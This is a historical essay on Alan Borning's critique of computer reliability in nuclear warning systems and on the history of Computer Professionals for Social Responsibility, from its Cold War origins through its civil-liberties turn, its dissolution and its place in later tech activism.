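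Plans for a limited nuclear war depended even more on untested equipment. Commanders would need working communications for days or months while warheads exploded around them. The electromagnetic pulse from a 1962 nuclear test in the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, 800 miles away, and modern chips are far more sensitive. Retired general Brent Scowcroft pointed out that a controlled war also requires someone on the other side to negotiate with, but that striking the enemy's leaders is one of the most efficient forms of attack.

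Borning applied the same reasoning to AI. The military wanted computers to merge reports from many sensors into one picture, which would leave people less time to check the result. He warned that computers, including the AI systems of the day, were "notoriously lacking in common sense" and typically would not indicate when they had exceeded their abilities. A battle-management program built from experts' rules would probably give useful answers only in situations the experts had foreseen. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an article by other computing professionals, makes a similar argument against relying on expert systems in nuclear weapons.

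Modern AI learns mostly from data instead of hand-written rules, so Borning's description of expert systems no longer fits. Testing is still difficult because there is no record of real nuclear attacks to learn from. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That still allows AI in warning and analysis, where Borning expected trouble. According to The Week's *How likely is an accidental nuclear incident?*, experts and US officials at a high-level discussion of AI in nuclear defence cited an "inability to verify and scrutinise AI decision making".

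### How much Borning claimed

Borning, like most people who had reviewed the false alerts of 1980, thought the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles. He credited the human checks and the rule that two kinds of sensor must agree.

Later evidence suggests that the November 1979 false alert was more serious than Borning knew. According to records held by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack "was underway". After the 1980 incidents, Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". Brown nevertheless shared Borning's confidence in people. He warned Carter to be prepared for another false alert but expected "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis, according to documents collected in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

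Borning could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had failed too. His main evidence of trouble in Soviet command was the shooting down of a Korean airliner on 1 September 1983, more than two hours after it had entered Soviet airspace. On 26 September, a new Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and reported it as such. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles.

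The incident became widely known only in the 1990s, too late for any version of Borning's article to include it. It fits his argument closely because it involved an unforeseen natural event during a tense period and a person who had just enough time to doubt the machine.

Borning argued that there was "considerable doubt" that a military computer could be reliable enough when the consequence of failure was nuclear war, but he did not try to show that one would fail. In 1987 he wrote that an isolated computer or operator error was "probably not a primary risk". He was more worried about several things going wrong at once, such as a false alert during a crisis in which both sides had already raised their readiness. The Union of Concerned Scientists later reached a similar view after reviewing past incidents, in most of which only one or two things had gone wrong.

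Engineering alone could not remove that danger, so Borning concluded that nuclear war was a political problem that needed political solutions, though he said little about what those should be. The most specific idea in the article was Blair's "no immediate second use", under which the United States would wait 24 hours after a Soviet attack before striking back. Missiles on submarines could survive that long. Borning thought the policy would make crises much more stable, but he did not know whether the communications needed to order retaliation would survive too.

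## CPSR after the Cold War and its place in computing activism

Within three years of Borning's 1987 article, the danger that had brought CPSR's members together seemed to be passing. In 1990 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved the hands of its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe, from six to ten minutes before midnight. In 1991 it moved them to seventeen.

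By then CPSR already worked on many issues besides weapons. Gary Chapman, its executive director, recalled that the work on civil liberties had started more or less by accident in the mid-1980s. He and Severo Ornstein wanted more variety in the newsletter, and people were sending in good articles on computers and privacy. After CPSR printed some of them, civil liberties groups began to treat it as an ally. Another group of CPSR members began working on conditions in computerized workplaces.

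The best-known result of this early work concerned the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's central database of crime records, which is still in use. When the FBI planned an upgrade, CPSR's civil liberties group objected on privacy grounds and argued that the system was unreliable and could produce false matches, much as CPSR had argued about warning computers. After CPSR published a report in 1988, the FBI dropped a proposed feature for tracking people's movements, including those of people not charged with any crime. Eric Roberts, CPSR's president in 1991, wrote that the report had received public credit for the decision. Finn and DuPont write at one point that the FBI dropped the whole system, but Roberts's words, which they quote in a note, refer only to the tracking feature.

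### Members, money and a new backer

CPSR was at its largest in 1988 and 1989, with 21 chapters and about 3,100 dues-paying members. Membership fell to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995.

CPSR had financial trouble even at its peak. The foundations that had supported it in the early years stopped giving, and it nearly ran out of money to pay its staff. Roberts, then its secretary, called the 1989 fiscal crisis the worst since CPSR's founding. When Chapman announced that he was leaving to run a project on technology policy, CPSR could not afford to replace him immediately. Its leaders disagreed about whether to continue its work on military issues, take up several subjects at once, or close down. Terry Winograd, as president, asked those at the 1989 annual meeting to look for new ways of using computers to benefit people.

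In 1990, CPSR received help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a new organization for defending civil liberties online. Its founders were Mitch Kapor, who had started the software company Lotus; the libertarian programmer John Gilmore; and John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead. One of the EFF's first acts was to give CPSR $275,000 on condition that it work on the same cause. This was the largest single donation CPSR ever received, and Finn and DuPont think it probably saved CPSR from collapse.

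The change showed immediately in CPSR's autumn 1990 newsletter, which led with a long essay by Barlow about hackers and reprinted the EFF's mission statement and its legal analysis of the Bill of Rights. Barlow also gave the main speech at that year's annual meeting. But CPSR did not side with the EFF on everything. The same newsletter raised privacy concerns about Lotus Marketplace, a database of households and businesses that Kapor's old company was developing with the credit bureau Equifax.

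It is hard to tell how many members left because of the new programme rather than the end of the Cold War. The first membership count after the peak dates from 1991, when the Cold War was ending and the EFF's money had already arrived.

### The objections of 1991

CPSR's leaders held a retreat in early 1991 to discuss its future, and several of the founders sent complaints beforehand. Winograd wrote that lawyers were producing most of the civil liberties work, and that their arguments were "legal and social ones, not technical ones". He thought his own professional knowledge had little to do with that work, and believed the same was true of most members. Ornstein could not see how CPSR's expertise qualified it to comment on most of the underlying problems. Lucy Suchman remarked that people had long used "drift" and "development" interchangeably to describe CPSR's course. Jeff Johnson, a board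 member, wanted to revive the work on reliability, because the armed forces would go on using computers in critical systems whatever happened to the Soviet Union.

Winograd and Ornstein were defending the idea on which they had built CPSR, that a programmer could tell the public something about a missile-warning system that a lawyer could not. Their objection applies well to the EFF's legal analysis, since a lawyer is the better guide to whether the Fourth Amendment protects electronic mail. It applies less well to the FBI campaign, where CPSR's doubts about the data were part of the case, or to the encryption debate, which CPSR entered in 1991 and which people can't follow without some understanding of how encryption works.

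The new approach also brought CPSR influence. CPSR had hired Marc Rotenberg, who directed its Washington office, for his ability to deal directly with government officials. Finn and DuPont judge this lobbying "highly effective", though their main example is evidence of access more than of results. Rotenberg personally handed Vice President Al Gore a CPSR report on the National Information Infrastructure, the Clinton administration's plan for a national data network. CPSR wanted the network to serve communities and the public interest as well as business.

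CPSR achieved a clearer outcome with Sematech, a Texas consortium of chip makers that the Pentagon partly funded. CPSR led a successful campaign to make the consortium consult environmental groups and labour unions.

Lobbying was a large step for CPSR, whose 1983 guidelines had ruled out campaigning for specific legislation. It also required CPSR to take positions its members had never agreed on. Winograd suggested splitting CPSR into one organization for civil liberties and another for what he called a "left-wing computer-professional community". Something close to this happened in 1994, when Rotenberg left to lead a separate privacy organization. The EFF's money had run out by about the same time.

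### What CPSR started, and how it ended

CPSR founded or helped to spread several institutions, some of which outlived it:

- **Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC):** CPSR and the Fund for Constitutional Government launched this Washington privacy group in 1994, with Rotenberg at its head.
- **Computers, Freedom and Privacy:** CPSR began this annual conference in 1991 and ran it until 1995. The Association for Computing Machinery took over in 1999, and the conference continued until 2015.
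- **Participatory design conferences:** CPSR hosted the first US conference on participatory design, a Scandinavian labour practice from the 1970s in which workers help to design the systems they will use.
- **Directions and Implications of Advanced Computing (DIAC):** CPSR sponsored these conferences on the social effects of computing from 1987.
- **Norbert Wiener Award:** From 1987 CPSR gave this prize for social and professional responsibility, named after the mathematician who coined the word "cybernetics" and wrote about the social effects of automation.

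CPSR also obtained a $5,000 grant in 1991 to organize the first meeting of Privacy International, now a well-known British charity.

The Wiener Award winners reflect CPSR's changing interests quite closely. The first award went to David Parnas for his campaign against SDI, and the third to Daniel McCracken, who had organized computer professionals against anti-missile systems in the late 1960s. The winners in 1994 and 1995 had brought computers and network access to people who lacked them, and the 1996 award went to Phil Zimmermann, inventor of the email encryption program PGP. CPSR returned to weapons in 2001, when it honoured Nira Schwartz and Theodore Postol for exposing false test results in a later missile-defence programme. Ornstein and Laura Gould won in 1991 for guiding CPSR through its early years, but Borning never received the award.

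Doug Schuler, a long-standing member, announced CPSR's end on 7 May 2013. In *CPSR dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, Schuler (2013) wrote that the age of participatory membership organizations was apparently over. He doubted that this was a good thing and said he would welcome another group as broad as CPSR. He pointed out that hundreds of organizations, perhaps thousands, now worked on the problems CPSR had once tried to publicize. He thought launch-on-warning was "probably still pertinent" and cheap drones certainly were. CPSR gave no Norbert Wiener Award between 2008 and its last year, when the final one went to Chapman, who had died in 2010.

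### How historians judge CPSR

Finn and DuPont's 2020 article is the most detailed history of CPSR's first decade. They interviewed Borning and six others, and used newsletters, memos and letters from the papers of Winograd and Roberts at Stanford, as well as CPSR records at the Charles Babbage Institute in Minnesota. They quote Parnas's resignation letter from a copy in Borning's files. Borning, Ornstein, Suchman and Winograd commented on the article, though Finn and DuPont warn that people who lived through these events may not recognize the article's account of them.

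Finn and DuPont place CPSR between two earlier histories of computing. Paul Edwards's *The Closed World* describes how Cold War planners came to treat the whole world as a system that computers could model and control. Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* traces the later Silicon Valley belief that networked computers would set individuals free. Finn and DuPont argue that CPSR began by attacking the Cold War view and ended up adopting much of the Silicon Valley one, as its members moved from wanting to limit what computers did to wanting more computing, suitably designed.

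Finn and DuPont explain the change with two terms from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg. A "substantivist" holds that technology carries its own values and shapes society accordingly. An "instrumentalist" sees it as a neutral tool that people can use for good or bad ends. Finn and DuPont call early CPSR substantivist and the later organization instrumentalist. They think the later view left CPSR badly placed to resist the growing power of the computer industry, because any company could say that its purposes were good.

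The later half of this account is easier to accept, because CPSR's papers of the early 1990s do recommend technology for solving social problems. A statement it released in 1991 supported privacy tools partly because they would "strengthen economic competitiveness". But the early argument was mostly that computers would fail at one particular job, which a person can believe while still thinking of computers as neutral tools. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman did not object to AI research as such, and Smith accepted that software could help to land aeroplanes.

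Finn and DuPont also criticize CPSR's members for defining responsible computing (the idea that computer professionals answer to the public for how their work is used) by what well-paid professionals could see. Workers in the nearby chip plants handled toxic chemicals and put up with racist abuse. For them, Finn and DuPont argue, responsible computing would have had to address workplace safety, pollution and basic rights. The criticism is fair for the early CPSR, which said little about how computers were made. The Sematech campaign is a partial exception, since it tried to give unions and environmental groups a voice in chip-making, but it came near the end of the decade Finn and DuPont describe.

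The historian Rebecca Slayton's *Speaking as scientists* compares how physicists and computer professionals answered Reagan in the Star Wars dispute. Physicists discussed simple systems governed by physical laws, while computer professionals discussed complex systems and how people produce them. In *Disciplining Technopolitics*, Slayton argues that experts gave their predictions about Star Wars authority by basing them on the accepted mathematical rules of their disciplines, and that different disciplines gave their members different kinds of political authority.

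Computer scientists found the dispute over SDI harder to settle than their argument might suggest. Science Codex's *Who Speaks For Science?* reports a talk in which Slayton asked how anyone could expect the most complex computer system yet built to work the first time, and what knowledge would end the argument. John McCarthy's reply to CPSR shows the difficulty. He said that no law of computer science ruled SDI out, and he was right that the critics had no such law.

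In the quarrel of 1991, Winograd and Ornstein feared that CPSR was giving up the authority of technical expertise. Slayton's comparison suggests that this authority had been open to challenge even when CPSR spoke about software. Her work does not refute Finn and DuPont, who cover a longer period and examine what happened inside CPSR.

### Borning's later work

Borning spent 1989–90, when CPSR was in financial crisis, on sabbatical at Xerox's research centre in Cambridge, England. He is not among the members Finn and DuPont quote from the 1991 retreat.

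Borning's research later moved from programming languages to human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Some of it concerned value sensitive design, an approach associated with his University of Washington colleague Batya Friedman, in which designers consider human values such as privacy throughout the technical work. He also worked on UrbanSim, which simulates how a city might develop over 20 to 30 years so that officials and the public can examine the effects of a decision about roads or land use before making it.

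OneBusAway, another of his projects, gives bus riders live arrival information, and an addition called StopInfo helps blind and low-vision riders. The Living Voters Guide was an experiment in using social media to inform voters. Since retiring in 2016, Borning has served on the board of the Open Transit Software Foundation, the non-profit that now looks after OneBusAway.

In his biography, Borning describes his later projects as a turn to new research topics. All of them have a public purpose, so a reader might see them as a continuation of his time in CPSR, but he does not make that connection himself.

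Borning returned to the subject in public on 30 November 2016, in the conversation with Winograd at the University of Washington. The Tech Policy Lab describes the conversation's theme as the meeting of personal politics and technical expertise, but does not summarize what either man said. Finn and DuPont cite the event as a source for the difficult questions that military AI raised for CPSR members from the anti-war movement.

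Borning stated his later views more directly in his work on "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's name for offering free services and profiting from the personal data they collect. He and the German researcher Volker Wulf organized a panel on it for CHI 2020, the main conference on human–computer interaction. In *SurveillanceCapitalism@CHI*, Borning, Friedman and colleagues (2020) argued that this business model funds valuable services but threatens privacy and democracy, and that their field had failed to examine it. The organizers invited more than half a dozen researchers from industry. All of them thought the topic was important, but none would take part, some because speaking about it publicly would put them in too difficult a position.

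Each panellist disclosed how they benefited from the companies under discussion. Borning reported that he had received grants and gifts from Google, that three of his doctoral students had worked there, and that other students of his had gone to Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook. His department had also accepted large gifts from the industry. He called the situation "fraught with risks" but wanted the debate to stay constructive. The panel proposal does not mention CPSR.

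### Comparisons with activism today

Finn and DuPont compare CPSR with present-day activism. They begin with the Tech Workers Coalition and the protests by Google employees, and end by recommending CPSR as a model for professionals who are willing to act against their own economic interests. They don't recommend everything about CPSR, but they think activists should recover its early readiness to ask whether a technology should exist, and not just how to use it well.

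On 10 October 2025, two of CPSR's founders, Suchman and Winograd, discussed AI at Stanford HAI's public event *Generative Frictions*. According to the announcement, the conversation would revisit how CPSR formed in "an earlier moment of technological and political distress" and what this meant for current politics. Suchman now studies the military use of AI and belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Her biography in the announcement lists her as a CPSR board member from 1982 to 1990, which suggests that a board of some kind existed before CPSR registered as a non-profit.

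CPSR gets less attention in other recent work on computing activism. In *From Tech Lash to Tech Fash*, Huber, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) proposed a workshop on the past decade of organizing and complained that computing is too preoccupied with the new. They planned to look back at earlier generations of computing activists, but named no particular group in their summary.

For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 American tech workers and union staff who had organized their workplaces. Their short history of the movement starts with Computer People for Peace and the IBM Black Workers Alliance in the 1960s and 1970s and moves on to the drivers, guards and cafeteria workers who organized in Silicon Valley from the 1990s. It leaves out CPSR, perhaps because the study is about labour organizing and CPSR never presented itself as a labour group.

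In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) write about military AI, CPSR's original subject. They argue that AI researchers share responsibility for AI-enabled weapons even when they do not build them, because their field takes military money and supplies the methods. They recommend groups including Science for the People, which dates from the Vietnam War, and the Stop Killer Robots campaign. They also cite the Google employees who pressed the company not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone images. They advise researchers to refuse military funding where they can, and acknowledge that this is easier for a tenured professor than for a student on a visa.
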